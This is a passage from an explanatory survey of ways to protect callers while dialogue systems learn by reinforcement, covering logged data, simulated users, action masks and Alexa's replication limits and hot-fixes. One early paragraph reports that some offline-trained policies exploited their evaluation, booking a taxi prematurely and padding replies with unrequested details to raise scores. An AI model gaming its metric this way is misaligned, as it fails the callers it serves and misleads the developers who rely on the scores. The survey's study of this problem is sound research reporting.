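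Ramachandran and colleagues tested CASPI on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 dialogues between people playing tourists and information clerks. CASPI raised the success rate of MinTL, a system built on a pretrained language model, from 74.9% to 85.6%. With a tenth of the training data, the success rate was 66.9% without CASPI and 78.6% with the best version of CASPI. A company with few recordings could therefore benefit most from finding out which turns matter.

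These success rates come from comparing the system's replies with recorded dialogues, so no caller could react to a bad reply. The researchers found that some policies trained on little data had learned to exploit this. One booked a taxi before it knew the destination or departure time. Others gave long replies full of details nobody had asked for, since leaving one out could lower the score. Evaluators rated the system's replies as more appropriate when CASPI also used one person's comparisons of pairs of replies for 40 dialogues.

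### Going live after learning from logs

A policy trained cautiously on logs can also get worse when it starts learning from live calls. Some offline methods deliberately keep their value estimates for unfamiliar actions low. *Cal-QL* (2023) describes how one of them, conservative Q-learning, produced estimates outside the range of true values. When live learning began, the policy lost what it had learned offline and needed a lot of new experience to recover.

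Suppose confirming is really worth 12 points, but the cautious estimate is 5. Once live, the system explores by asking for the restaurant's name and gets a return of 7. It now rates this worse action above confirming and will keep taking it until further calls correct the estimates. Cal-QL reduces the problem by calibrating the estimates before live learning starts.

Even a policy trained with Cal-QL can get worse at first. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) distinguishes "unlearning", a drop from which the policy can recover, from "forgetting", which destroys its head start almost beyond recovery. The paper suggests that some unlearning may be unavoidable because live experience differs from the recordings. The existing algorithms it examined performed worse when the old data were removed, which is a reason to keep recordings in the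 replay store after launch.

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) groups the proposed causes of such drops in performance into forgetting, differences between old and new data, and overestimated values. A live dialogue system could have all three problems at once, so a single remedy may not protect every caller.

### Have pretrained language models removed the cold start?

A large language model has been trained on huge amounts of text before it talks to its first caller. It can usually understand a request, ask a sensible question and follow written instructions, so it does not start by choosing actions at random. But it may still fail many callers, and reinforcement learning can make the model worse.

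In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to handle airline customers. The models could look up and change reservations, and another language model played the customer. A dialogue counted as a success only if it left the database in the correct state. The researchers tested each version on 50 new tasks, with four attempts at each.

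| Version | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| First attempt at rewarding each turn | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Revised rewards for each turn | 66.7% | 69.5% |

Before any reinforcement learning, both models did much better than a random policy could, but they still failed more than a third of the customers. The starting level also depends heavily on the model. In the same comparison, GPT-4.1 nano completed 14.0% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.0%, so choosing a better model could help early callers more than any of the training did.

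With 200 test dialogues, each rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, assuming the attempts are independent. The larger model's gain of 11.5 points is probably not due to chance, but the smaller model's gain of 2.9 points could be. The drops of 6.5 and 4 points could each be due to chance too, but both models did worse after training with the same faulty rewards, and the larger model's results differ by 14 points between the two reward designs in the middle rows.

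The faulty design gave the model 0.3 points whenever it looked something up. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed dialogues, so these points did not help the model learn how to succeed. Removing them did not guarantee progress either. With rewards for the outcome only, the smaller model's performance fell significantly after 70 training steps. The larger model, trained with a simpler algorithm, finished at 54.0% after 480 steps of 32 dialogues each. It did no better than before, despite about 15,000 dialogues of practice.

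Modecrua and colleagues report a success rate of about 56% during training for two larger-model runs, one of which later scored 68% on the test and the other 54%. An operator who watched only the training calls could not have told which policy would do better. The training tasks and simulated customers differed from those in the test, so the 56% is not directly comparable with the starting level of 58%. It does show that a model can keep failing more than four in ten customers while it learns.

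The algorithms are also poorly suited to live training. They have the model attempt the same task four times and reward the attempts that do better than the group's average. This works with a simulated customer, but a real one will not make the same request four times to help train the system.

*MUA-RL* (2025) trained tool-using models with GPT-4o simulating the customer and tested them on an earlier version of the airline benchmark, which casts doubt on Modecrua and colleagues' claim to have published the first such results. *SpeechGym* (2026) extends this kind of training to voice agents, in an environment that uses audio instead of text but judges success as the benchmark does.

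Logged conversations remain useful for training language models. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), one assistant was trained to write the next reply in real conversations, and another language model scored each reply. Assistants trained on whole conversations with simulated users consistently matched or beat it only when the simulator was sufficiently human-like. A company with good logs but a poor simulator may therefore do as well by training on single replies, although scoring a single reply doesn't measure whether the whole call would have succeeded.

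Success with simulated customers may also poorly predict success with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in the original benchmark with people and found that the two groups behaved differently. A company starting from a language model should therefore measure the model's success rate on real calls before training it further, and use that rate as the minimum for each updated version. It can train a copy in the meantime, so that a failed training run wastes computing time but doesn't affect callers.

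## Train against simulated users first

Unlike a recorded caller, a simulated caller can react to replies that the original operator never gave. A company can therefore train a new policy on simulated callers, so that real callers are spared its early mistakes, and let it take real calls only once it works. However, the policy may learn to handle the simulator instead of people.

### How an agenda-based simulator works

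Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007) introduced the agenda-based simulator for developers with no recorded dialogues to start from, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. Each simulated caller has a goal made up of constraints (Chinese food, in the centre) and requests (the restaurant's name and phone number). It also has an agenda, a stack of the things it still has to say, with the most urgent on top and a goodbye at the bottom.

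On each turn the simulator takes a random, usually small, number of items off the top of the stack, and these become the caller's reply. Each item in the system's next reply adds a new item to the top. A clean-up step deletes duplicates and any question the system has already answered. The table shows three turns adapted from one of their examples.

| Moment | Agenda, from the top down |
|---|---|
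| Before the caller's first turn | give food (Chinese), give area (centre), ask name, ask phone, goodbye |
| Before the second turn | correct the food, give price (cheap), give area, ask name, ask phone, goodbye |
| Before the third turn | say yes, give price, give area, ask name, ask phone, goodbye |
| After the third turn | ask name, ask phone, goodbye |

On the first turn, the simulator takes one item off its stack and asks for Chinese food. The system mishears this as Japanese and asks what price range the user wants for a Japanese meal. In response, the simulator adds "cheap" to its goal, puts an item for the price on the stack, and places a correction of the food above it. On the second turn, it again takes one item, so it corrects the food and leaves the price for later. The system then asks whether Chinese is right. On the third turn, the simulator takes three items and answers yes,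 somewhere cheap in the centre.

The agenda model produces dialogue acts and introduces no recognition errors. The mistake on the first turn came from a separate error model, which sits between the simulated caller and the system. At a semantic error rate of 20%, it corrupts about one act in five. On that turn, it might give the belief tracker Japanese with a confidence of 0.5 and Chinese with 0.3.

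A designer can set the probabilities by hand or learn them from dialogues. Learning them is difficult because nobody can observe a real caller's agenda. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young estimate that a model allowing any change to the agenda would need about 10⁵⁰ parameters. They reduce this to 400 by sorting the system's acts into 20 kinds of situation and the possible additions to the agenda into 20 kinds of response. Their algorithm lists the agendas that could have produced what a caller said, weights each by its probability, re-estimates the 400 parameters from the weighted list, and repeats.

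### What the first callers are spared

In a typical training run by Schatzmann and colleagues, a policy started at random and practised on 60,000 simulated dialogues. Its average reward levelled off after about 25,000. A phone line with 50 calls a night would take 500 nights to collect 25,000 dialogues, and the early callers would have heard randomly chosen replies. Simulated dialogues add nothing to the safety loss because they involve no real users.

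The simulator also helps a random policy learn. A person who gets senseless replies hangs up, but a simulated caller with items left on its agenda can take the initiative and continue towards its goal. Some of these dialogues succeed, so the policy gets the early rewards it needs.

Schatzmann and colleagues then tested a trained policy with 40 people, who had to find a bar, hotel or restaurant in a fictitious town. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues, or 90.6%. Even with a margin of error of about 5 points, that is well above the acceptable levels in the later Shanghai experiments. None of the participants had to use the random policy. Other simulator-trained policies did worse. In the 2011 Cambridge trial, one trained to convergence supplied everything the task required in only 63.7% of calls.

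### What changes when people call

Recognition errors explain most of the failures among those 160 dialogues. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* reports a 98% completion rate for the 84 dialogues in which the system's semantic accuracy was above 90%. That corresponds to 82 successes, which leaves 63 in the other 76 dialogues, or 83%. Thirteen of the fifteen failures therefore came from the dialogues with lower accuracy, although these may have been harder in other ways too. When the system understood people, the policy did at least as well with them as with simulated callers, with whom it completed 93% or 94% of tasks.

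Real errors also follow different patterns from simulated ones. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues point out that recognition errors depend mostly on how words sound, whereas a semantic error model works on meanings. It might swap "Indian" for "French" as often as for "Italian". Training on such errors doesn't teach a policy to be especially careful with "Indian" and "Italian", which a real recogniser is more likely to confuse.

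The policy can also come to rely on regularities that people don't share. If the simulator's rules put a correction on the stack whenever the system gets something wrong, the policy learns that a caller who doesn't object has agreed, so it can drop its confirmations and save the turns. Suppose the system gets each of three slots wrong 10% of the time, and people object to only 60% of the mistakes. Then 4% of values stay wrong, and the share of dialogues with at least one wrong value is

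1 − 0.96³ ≈ 0.12

In simulation the share is zero, so nothing in the training results warns the designer.

The mix of user goals in a simulator can also bias the policy trained on it. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) reports that two-thirds of the goals in its restaurant data were requests for information and one-third were reservations. Policies trained on that mix favoured information requests, especially early on, so the researchers added reservation goals until the two were even. A company would have to add goals in the same way for any kind of call that is rare in its data but matters to the caller.

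Making a simulator's language more varied can lower its overall quality. Shi and colleagues built six simulators and asked people to rate the dialogues. An agenda-based simulator that filled in sentence templates used 180 different words and was rated 2.4 for diversity and 4.50 overall. One that reused sentences from real dialogues used 383 different words and was rated 3.9 for diversity but 3.74 overall, partly because the reused sentences fitted the conversation less well. Shi and colleagues also warn against comparing policies by their scores on the simulators they were trained on. A policy trained on a difficult simulator may score lower there but do better with people, because its training included more complicated situations.

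A stricter test is to run each policy on a simulator it was not trained on. Kreyssig and colleagues built a neural simulator that learned from recorded calls to a restaurant system and produced sentences instead of dialogue acts. It could also change its goal when the system had no matching restaurant. They trained one policy on this simulator and another on an agenda-based one, then tested each policy on the other simulator and with people. The policy trained on the neural simulator did better in both tests. The benefit of learning from real callers seems to have outweighed the loss of hand-designed consistency, at least on a task with plenty of recordings.

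### Deep Dyna-Q: extra practice between real calls

A simulator built before launch keeps whatever errors it started with. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead has the system learn a model of its users while it serves them. This "world model" is a small neural network that takes the state of the dialogue and the system's last action, and predicts the user's next act, the reward and whether the dialogue will end.

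After each real dialogue, the system updates its policy from what happened, then updates the world model to better predict what the user did. Finally, it holds *K* practice dialogues (for example, 10) with the world model and updates the policy from those too.

The task was booking cinema tickets. All the policies started with 100 dialogues from a crude rule-based system, and most of the world models had first trained on human conversations. The table gives success rates after a given number of real dialogues, first with an agenda-style program as the user and then with people.

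| Practice dialogues per real one | Program, after 100 | People, after 100 | People, after 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6% | 0.0% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 46.2% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 66.2% | 55.6% | 64.2% |

Practice helped greatly, and it helped more with people than with the program. After 100 dialogues, the policy without practice still asked for details one by one in a fixed order, and it failed when a user answered a question with a question. The results with people average only two training runs per policy, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

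With Deep Dyna-Q, people still had to talk to a policy that was learning. If 65% is the acceptable level, even the policy with ten practice dialogues was slightly below it after 150 real ones. Like the faster algorithms, Deep Dyna-Q shortens the period of poor performance, but a company would still want to train the policy elsewhere before letting users talk to it.

Errors in the world model limit what practice can do. Suppose real callers accept an immediate offer half the time, and a confirmation first raises success to 65%. If the world model wrongly predicts that callers accept an immediate offer 80% of the time, and real and imaginary dialogues count equally, the policy's estimate for the offer with *K* = 10 is

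(0.50 + 10 × 0.80) / 11 ≈ 0.77

so it stops confirming. Without practice it would have kept the better habit. More practice makes this worse, because the imaginary dialogues outnumber the real ones that could correct it.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect by freezing the world model after its first training. With ten practice dialogues per real one, the policy reached 64.1% after 300 simulated-user dialogues if the world model was frozen, and 78.4% if it kept learning. With no practice, the policy reached 64.8%. Ten times as many dialogues with the simulated user itself, which is what a perfect world model would provide, gave 83.6%. They found that poor practice does little harm early, when the policy is worse than the model, but is likely to hurt a policy that has become good. Their system therefore reduces *K* late in training.

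### Language models in the part of the caller

Designers can now ask a large language model to play the caller, without building a stack or writing rules. The model speaks fluently on a wide range of topics, so its language is not as limited as that of earlier simulators. But a model trained to be a helpful assistant tends to play a caller who is more cooperative than real ones.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tests how this affects the systems that train on it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of one small language model as assistants, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a larger model instructed to play a user. Another was the same larger model fine-tuned on people's messages from real chatbot conversations. Other language models scored each conversation, and the scores below run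 from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Tested with the role-playing simulator | Tested with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned | 88.7 | 82.5 |

When each assistant is tested with the simulator it trained with, the role-play assistant does as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When the simulators are swapped, the role-play assistant does worse, and the gap widens as the conversation goes on because the fine-tuned simulator's later messages are harder to handle.

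In the same project, 283 people worked with pairs of assistants on writing tasks and chose the better reply at each turn. Compared with the untrained assistant, they preferred the role-play assistant 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time (95% interval, 54% to 62%). Role-play training had raised the score by 20 points with its own simulator and by 12 with the other one, yet people did not clearly prefer the result. The judges and tasks differed between the two tests, but a gain that carries over to a second simulator may not carry over to people.

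More elaborate role-play helped, but less than fine-tuning the simulator. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the assistant trained with plain role-play beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Adding real opening messages and assigned personalities, such as an impatient user, raised this to 61%, while training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68%. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned one raised the figure to 75%. A company may therefore gain more from its own call recordings than from a better model. However, the benchmark uses text chat and compares how many checklist items each reply satisfies, so it doesn't measure how often phone calls succeed.

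*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* looks at customer service, which is closer to the restaurant line. The study gave 165 airline and shop tasks to 451 people and to 31 simulators, all talking to the same agent. It scores each habit by comparing how often it occurs in the two groups:

score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

*M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Short turns made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. An overall index averages scores like these for four kinds of behaviour with two other scores, one for how often the agent succeeds and one for how the user rates it. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

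Simulated customers gave more information at once and complained less than real ones, which made the agent's task easier. It succeeded with 63.6% of people and with up to 77.8% of simulated customers, depending on the simulator. If the acceptable level were 65%, a developer who tested only with the most favourable simulator would deploy a system that falls short with real people, believing it exceeded the threshold by nearly 13 points. In a small test, the researchers told one model how real customers differ and asked it to act like them. Some of its habits improved, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

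Newer general-purpose models have not closed the gap. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) reported that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded with 82.4% to 84.4% of customers played by three leading models, against 63.6% of people. The human figure matches the one in the earlier study, which used a GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused it, some of the gap comes from a better agent as well as easier customers.

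They trained their own simulator on human conversations, some of which included people's written reasons for sending each message. They also trained it on 13 awkward habits found in those conversations, such as changing the requirements little by little or declining to answer a clarifying question. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when nine other simulators played the user. This is good evidence that the training was less narrow, but it doesn't show whether the agents would do better with people. The role-play assistant had also improved with a simulator it had not trained on, yet people did not prefer it to the untrained one.

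### Checks before release

A developer can begin by testing the policy on several simulators it did not train with. These should be of different kinds, such as an agenda-based one and one fine-tuned on the company's calls, because several role-playing language models may all be too cooperative in the same way. If the success rate drops sharply on one simulator, someone should read the failed dialogues before concluding that the policy is at fault. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* found that agents did worse with four specialised simulators than with people, and attributed this to the simulators' failure to follow their instructions rather than to realistic behaviour.

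A company that already has a system in use can also check its simulator against real conversations. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, did this for a mental health chatbot. They fine-tuned a simulator on real sessions and trained a second model to tell simulated sessions from real ones. They then found the messages that revealed a session was simulated, and trained the simulator to prefer more convincing alternatives. They report that after three rounds, the failure rates in simulated and real conversations were strongly correlated. Most of them work for the company that makes the chatbot, so an outside test would be welcome. A correlation is enough to rank two versions of a system, but to tell whether either is above a minimum level of service, the simulated success rates have to match the real ones.

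The tests should include more recognition errors than the developer expects, because recognition on a public line can be far worse than in the laboratory, as it was on Let's Go. Suppose a policy succeeds in 85% of simulated dialogues at a semantic error rate of 10%, 75% at 20% and 62% at 30%. If the minimum acceptable success rate is 65%, the policy falls below it at an error rate of about 28%. An error rate of 18% in the first test calls would leave a margin of about 10 points for bad lines and unfamiliar accents. If the rate is 26%, the company should improve the recogniser or the policy before going further. The added errors should include confusions between words that sound alike, since random substitutions can miss the recogniser's most common mistakes.

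After simulation, people should test the system by calling it. The sim2real researchers suggest comparing many versions in simulation and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, with easy and hard ones from every subject the system covers. The closer the system's success rate is to the minimum, the more calls are needed. If 75% of trial calls succeed, about 75 calls are enough to put the lower end of the 95% interval above 65%. If 70% succeed, it takes about 325. Several calls from the same person provide less evidence than the same number from different people, and paid callers are likely to be more patient than the public, so a result just above the minimum is weak evidence that the system is good enough.

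The company should also leave learning on for some of the paid calls and compute the safety loss for those calls separately. A policy that passes with its weights fixed can still get worse when live updates begin, as the imitating policies did.

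## Limit the actions the learning policy may choose

Designers may not be sure how a policy will behave once live updates begin, but they can decide beforehand which actions it may try. They rule out actions that make no sense at a given point in the dialogue, and the system learns which of the others work best. This is the oldest way to protect callers from a learning system, and it works from the first call.

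### NJFun learned only the debatable choices

Singh and colleagues let NJFun learn only where experienced designers disagreed about what to do. The service needed the type of activity, the town and the time of day from each caller. The researchers fixed the order of the questions and the database search in advance. When NJFun asked for a detail, it could use an open prompt, such as "How may I help you?", or a narrower one that named the detail. After receiving a value, it could either move on or ask the caller to confirm it.

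NJFun described each point in the dialogue with seven features, including which detail it was working on, the recogniser's confidence and how often the system had already asked. These gave 62 possible states. NJFun could choose between two actions in 42 of these and had no choice in the rest. That still allowed 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, different policies, but the system only had to compare two actions at a time.

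For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 calls, and NJFun picked at random between the two actions whenever it had a choice. Only eight states had fewer than ten visits. The researchers computed the best policy from these calls and tested it on 124 calls from 21 other employees. They counted a call as complete only if NJFun searched for exactly the three details in the caller's assigned task. Completion rose from 52% to 64% (p = 0.059, just short of significance). A score that gave credit for partly correct searches rose significantly, but the callers' own ratings did not.

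For safety, the 52% matters more than the 64%, because it was measured while NJFun was exploring at random. In the 2011 Cambridge trial, a random policy with 11 actions supplied everything the task required in only 17.7% of calls. The tasks differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the restrictions. The restrictions also didn't fully protect NJFun's callers. If the acceptable level were 65%, the safety loss during training would be about 0.13 × 311 ≈ 40 failed calls.

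The learned policy may also have suited experienced callers better than new ones. On each caller's last four tasks, completion rose from 46% in training to 69% in the test. On the first two tasks, it fell from 66% to 55%, a drop that could be due to chance. A public line with many first-time callers might therefore have gained little.

Choosing randomly between sensible actions also let the researchers estimate how policies they had never deployed would perform. If every choice in a training call matches a policy, that call is a fair test of the policy. Eleven calls matched a policy that always used open prompts and always confirmed, and seven of them succeeded. Twelve matched the learned policy, and ten succeeded. But the researchers had derived the learned policy from these same calls, which biases its result upward, so its 64% success rate with new callers is the better estimate.

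### Rules that nominate several actions

The NJFun researchers could list the permitted actions for each of 62 states. A system that tracks probabilities has too many belief states to list, so it needs rules that determine the permitted actions during the dialogue. *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (Williams, 2008) describes such a system, built for a telephone dialler that connected callers to any of 50,000 AT&T employees.

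A conventional hand-written controller selects one action at each turn. Williams changed the dialler's controller so that it could allow several, and the learned policy took the allowed action with the highest Q-value. On the first turn, the controller allowed only asking whom the caller wanted. Later it could allow asking for the person's city if several employees shared the name, or asking which phone to ring if the person had both an office phone and a mobile. It allowed transferring the call only after the system had tried to confirm the name.

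Williams trained this system and an unrestricted one on between 10 and 10,000 simulated dialogues, repeating the training ten times for each amount. With enough dialogues, both did better than the original hand-written controller and levelled off at about the same success rate. The restricted system reached that rate with far fewer dialogues, and its results varied less between training runs. Callers to a live line benefit from that consistency because the system is trained only once. The similar final results suggest that the rules had not excluded anything valuable, at least for the simulated callers, who behaved the same way in training and testing.

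The method can misestimate values because the learned policy used only five features of the dialogue, while the controller could use other information to nominate actions. Two situations with the same five features may therefore allow different actions. If transferring the call is worth 18 points and the best alternative is worth 12, the method may assign both situations a value close to 18, even though the controller forbids the transfer in one of them.

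*A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) explains why companies want firm rules. A bank's system, for example, must always verify a password before it lets a caller transfer funds. A large penalty for breaking this rule would only express a preference for following it, not guarantee that the system does. Nominating actions also suits companies because their developers already write programs that output one action per turn, and would only need to make them output several for the learning policy to choose from.

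### One turn with an action mask

In a neural network, a developer can apply the same idea with an action mask, a list that contains a 1 for each permitted action and a 0 for each forbidden one. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, had the network output a probability for every action, multiplied each by its entry in the mask, and rescaled the results to sum to one:

new probability = mask × old probability / Σ(mask × old probability)

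A forbidden action gets a probability of exactly zero, whatever the network has learned. The system explores by drawing from the new probabilities, so it can't choose a forbidden action by chance.

The restaurant line from the first section has 16 actions. In the example there, the caller has just asked for Chinese food in the centre of town. The belief state gives "centre" a probability of 0.85 and "Chinese" 0.55, and the caller has almost certainly not mentioned a price range or a name. Suppose the designer writes three rules:

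1. Do not request a value for a slot if one value already has a probability of at least 0.5.
2. Do not confirm a slot, or ask the caller to choose between two of its values, if the caller has probably not mentioned it.
3. Do not offer a venue that matches more constraints than the caller has probably given.

| Type of action | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the caller to repeat | Yes | – |
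| Request a value | Price range | Area, food (rule 1) |
| Confirm a value | Area, food | Price range, name (rule 2) |
| Choose between two values | Area, food | Price range, name (rule 2) |
| Offer a venue | Matching one or two constraints | Matching three or four constraints (rule 3) |

Eight of the 16 actions remain. Without this limit, an untrained policy that chose actions uniformly at random would have picked a forbidden one half the time, for instance by asking "Did you want somewhere cheap?" when the caller had not mentioned price.

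Now suppose that the system makes a random draw on 30% of turns, as Su and colleagues' did at first, and that the rules exclude half the actions at every turn. Without the mask, 15% of turns would contain a forbidden action because of exploration alone. The share of six-turn dialogues with at least one would be

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.62

With the mask, it is zero. The system still explores almost as often, with the share of dialogues containing at least one action that the policy did not rate best falling only from 86% to 84%. The mask changes what callers hear when the system explores, and a needless confirmation of the area is easier to put up with than a question about something they never said.

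The mask also speeds up learning, because the system no longer uses calls to try bad actions. If it needs 180 tries of each action in some state to compare them reliably, uniform exploration takes 2,880 visits to that state with 16 actions and 1,440 with eight. Williams and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they trained a name dialler with 14 actions on a simulated user. Training was slower without their mask, which ruled out impossible actions such as placing a call before the system had found a number.

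### What a mask guarantees

A mask guarantees that the system never takes a forbidden action while the system's records meet the rule's condition. This guarantee is strong for facts the system can check directly, such as whether the caller has entered the right password, but weaker for anything that depends on speech recognition. In the example, there is a 15% chance that the caller did not ask for the centre, in which case rule 1 stops the system from asking for the area. The caller can still correct the mistake only because the rules let the system confirm the area. A designer should check that every rule leaves some way to correct a misunderstanding, and that the rules together never forbid every action.

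A mask also doesn't prevent a bad sequence of permitted actions. All three rules allow the system to confirm the food, and to keep confirming it turn after turn if the caller's answer is unclear. They also allow the loop that Chang and colleagues found, in which a half-trained policy asked the user to repeat until the user gave up. To stop such loops, a rule has to count what the system has already done. NJFun asked for each detail at most twice and then moved on, so no caller had to speak more than 12 times before the system searched the database. A limit on repeated questions ends the loop, but it doesn't ensure that the caller gets the right restaurant.

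Williams and colleagues added a check on whole dialogues. After each reinforcement learning update, their system tested whether the policy still chose the right actions in a set of example dialogues, and retrained the policy on those examples if it did not. A developer who noticed a bad sequence could add a corrected version to the set. This protects callers from mistakes the developer has seen, but the policy can still make mistakes in unfamiliar dialogues.

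A rule can also forbid the best action. In the first section's example, confirming the food was worth 12.4 points and offering a restaurant at once was worth 10. If a designer forbids confirming any value with a probability above 0.5, the rule lowers the value of every such call by 2.4 points, equivalent to 12 percentage points of success. More calls will not correct this, because the system never tries the forbidden action. The designer could suspend the rule in simulation, or for some of the paid test calls, and see whether results improve.

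A result from Williams and colleagues may show a mild form of this problem. They trained networks to reproduce a restaurant system's side of recorded dialogues with people. The best network without a mask gave the recorded reply on 55.6% of turns, and adding a mask lowered this to 52.7%. They did not explain the drop, and the recorded reply was not always the best one, but common-sense rules can evidently conflict with what a working system does.

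Developers also have to write the rules for each new task. For the restaurant dialogues, the mask and the other task-specific code came to about 250 lines. When Williams and colleagues turned to Microsoft's customer support for forgotten passwords and locked accounts, they found no obvious rules to write, because any question could sensibly follow any other. So they left the choice entirely to the network. Masks therefore help most when actions have clear preconditions, and least in troubleshooting, where the right question depends on what the caller has just described.

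### Limits on departure from the policy in service

A commercial voice assistant chooses among thousands of services, and developers add new ones all the time, so nobody can write preconditions for every choice. If the assistant already works reasonably well, its owner can instead limit how far each new policy departs from the current one. This limit applies to the difference between the finished policy and the one customers are using, whereas the trust region in TRACER restricts each update during learning.

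Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, developed a limit of this kind at Amazon's Alexa division. The policy decides which "skill", such as a music player or a shopping service, should handle a request. It learns from logged requests and a score for customer satisfaction. Kachuee and Lee measure how closely a new policy copies the old one by its replication:

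replication = 1 − ½ Σ |new probability − old probability|

The sum covers all the actions available for a request. Suppose a customer asks for a title that is both a song and a film. The old policy picks the music player with probability 0.90 and the film service with probability 0.10, and the new policy picks them with probabilities 0.80 and 0.20. The differences add up to 0.20, so the replication is 0.90.

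An expert then sets a permitted range for each domain, or type of request. One of their configurations was:

| Domain | Minimum replication | Maximum replication |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, home automation, notifications | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Music | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Knowledge questions | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| All others | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The new policy in the example is just within the range for music, but a change of that size would be far outside the range for shopping. A maximum below 1.00 requires the new policy to try something different. This makes sense where a mistake, such as playing the wrong song, does the customer little harm.

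Unlike a mask, the range can be violated. Training adds a penalty whenever replication falls outside the range, and adjusts the penalty's weight for each domain during training. Too light a penalty has little effect, and too heavy a penalty stops the policy from improving. With about 40 million logged requests in 27 domains, the method cut violations of the ranges in the table by 90% compared with training without limits. The reduction was 78% when every domain counted equally, so the method protected customers less well in some of the smaller domains. The estimated reward fell by about 1%.

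Kachuee and Lee then tested the method on live traffic, requiring the new policy to match the existing one's decisions at least 99% of the time in every domain. About 3 million customers used each policy for a week. The new policy made the same decision as the existing one 99.11% of the time, and its reward was 0.19% higher, a statistically significant gain. In a separate week-long test of the same size, they tried the method from *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (2022), which combines a model that copies the existing policy with one that explores. It matched the existing policy's decisions 98.13% of the time, missing the 99% target, and its reward was not significantly different from the existing policy's.

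A replication limit also caps the harm an update can do. If each request involves a single decision and replication averages 99%, the success rate can fall by at most 1 percentage point, even if every changed decision turns a success into a failure. In a six-turn dialogue, the new policy can depart from the old one at any turn, so the success rate could fall by up to 6 points. A company whose service succeeds 72% of the time could accept that risk if it needs a success rate of at least 65%.

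The same arithmetic limits improvement, because a system that makes a single decision per request can raise its success rate by at most 1 percentage point per update. A service that succeeds only 55% of the time would need at least ten updates to reach 65%. The limit suits a system that is already good enough, but it doesn't help a company that has no working system to copy. Small changes can also add up. If each of 50 updates changes at most 1% of the policy's decisions, the last policy could differ from the first on half of them. The company should therefore also compare each new policy with a fixed earlier version that it trusts.

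Skill routing is easier than running a whole dialogue, since each request gets one decision and one score. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, also concentrated on single decisions in Microsoft's virtual support agent, which avoids having to work out which of many turns caused a failure. Kachuee and Lee's results are therefore good evidence that a limit can keep a large system stable, but only indirect evidence about a policy that has to plan several turns ahead.

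### Rules for faults that customers report

A limit on average replication can miss a fault that affects few customers. A new shopping policy could agree with the old one on 99% of requests and get the rest wrong, all of them from people trying to reorder the same product. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes how Alexa's engineers respond to reports of serious faults like this by first adding a "hot-fix", a hand-written rule that handles the affected requests in place of the learned policy.

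A hot-fix can stop working when the policy changes, because its conditions depend partly on the policy's output. The engineers therefore keep examples of each reported fault and test every new policy on them before release. For each failed example, the test combines two probabilities: *C*, the certainty that the policy gets the example wrong, and *E*, the chance that the request reaches the policy instead of a hot-fix. The chance that both happen is at least

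*C* + *E* − 1

If *C* is 0.99 and *E* is 0.05, the result is 0.04, and the release can go ahead because the hot-fix still catches nearly all such requests. If the hot-fix has stopped recognising them and *E* is 0.90, the result is 0.89, and the test blocks the release until an engineer repairs the rule.

Hot-fixes accumulate, and the policy can't improve on requests it never handles. Ahuja and colleagues therefore also train the policy on the stored examples, giving the lowest possible reward to the action that caused the complaint and the highest to the action the customer wanted. They had about 50 examples from 10 to 15 faults, compared with about 90 million ordinary requests, so they made slightly altered copies of each example. Training corrected 70% of the failures in the training examples and all of those in the held-back examples, with negligible change to other requests in offline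 tests. There were fewer than 20 held-back examples, and they came from the same faults, so the result is little evidence of how well the method corrects new ones. The first customers affected by a fault also get no protection, because the engineers don't know about it until someone reports it.

### Rules around an agent that writes its own replies

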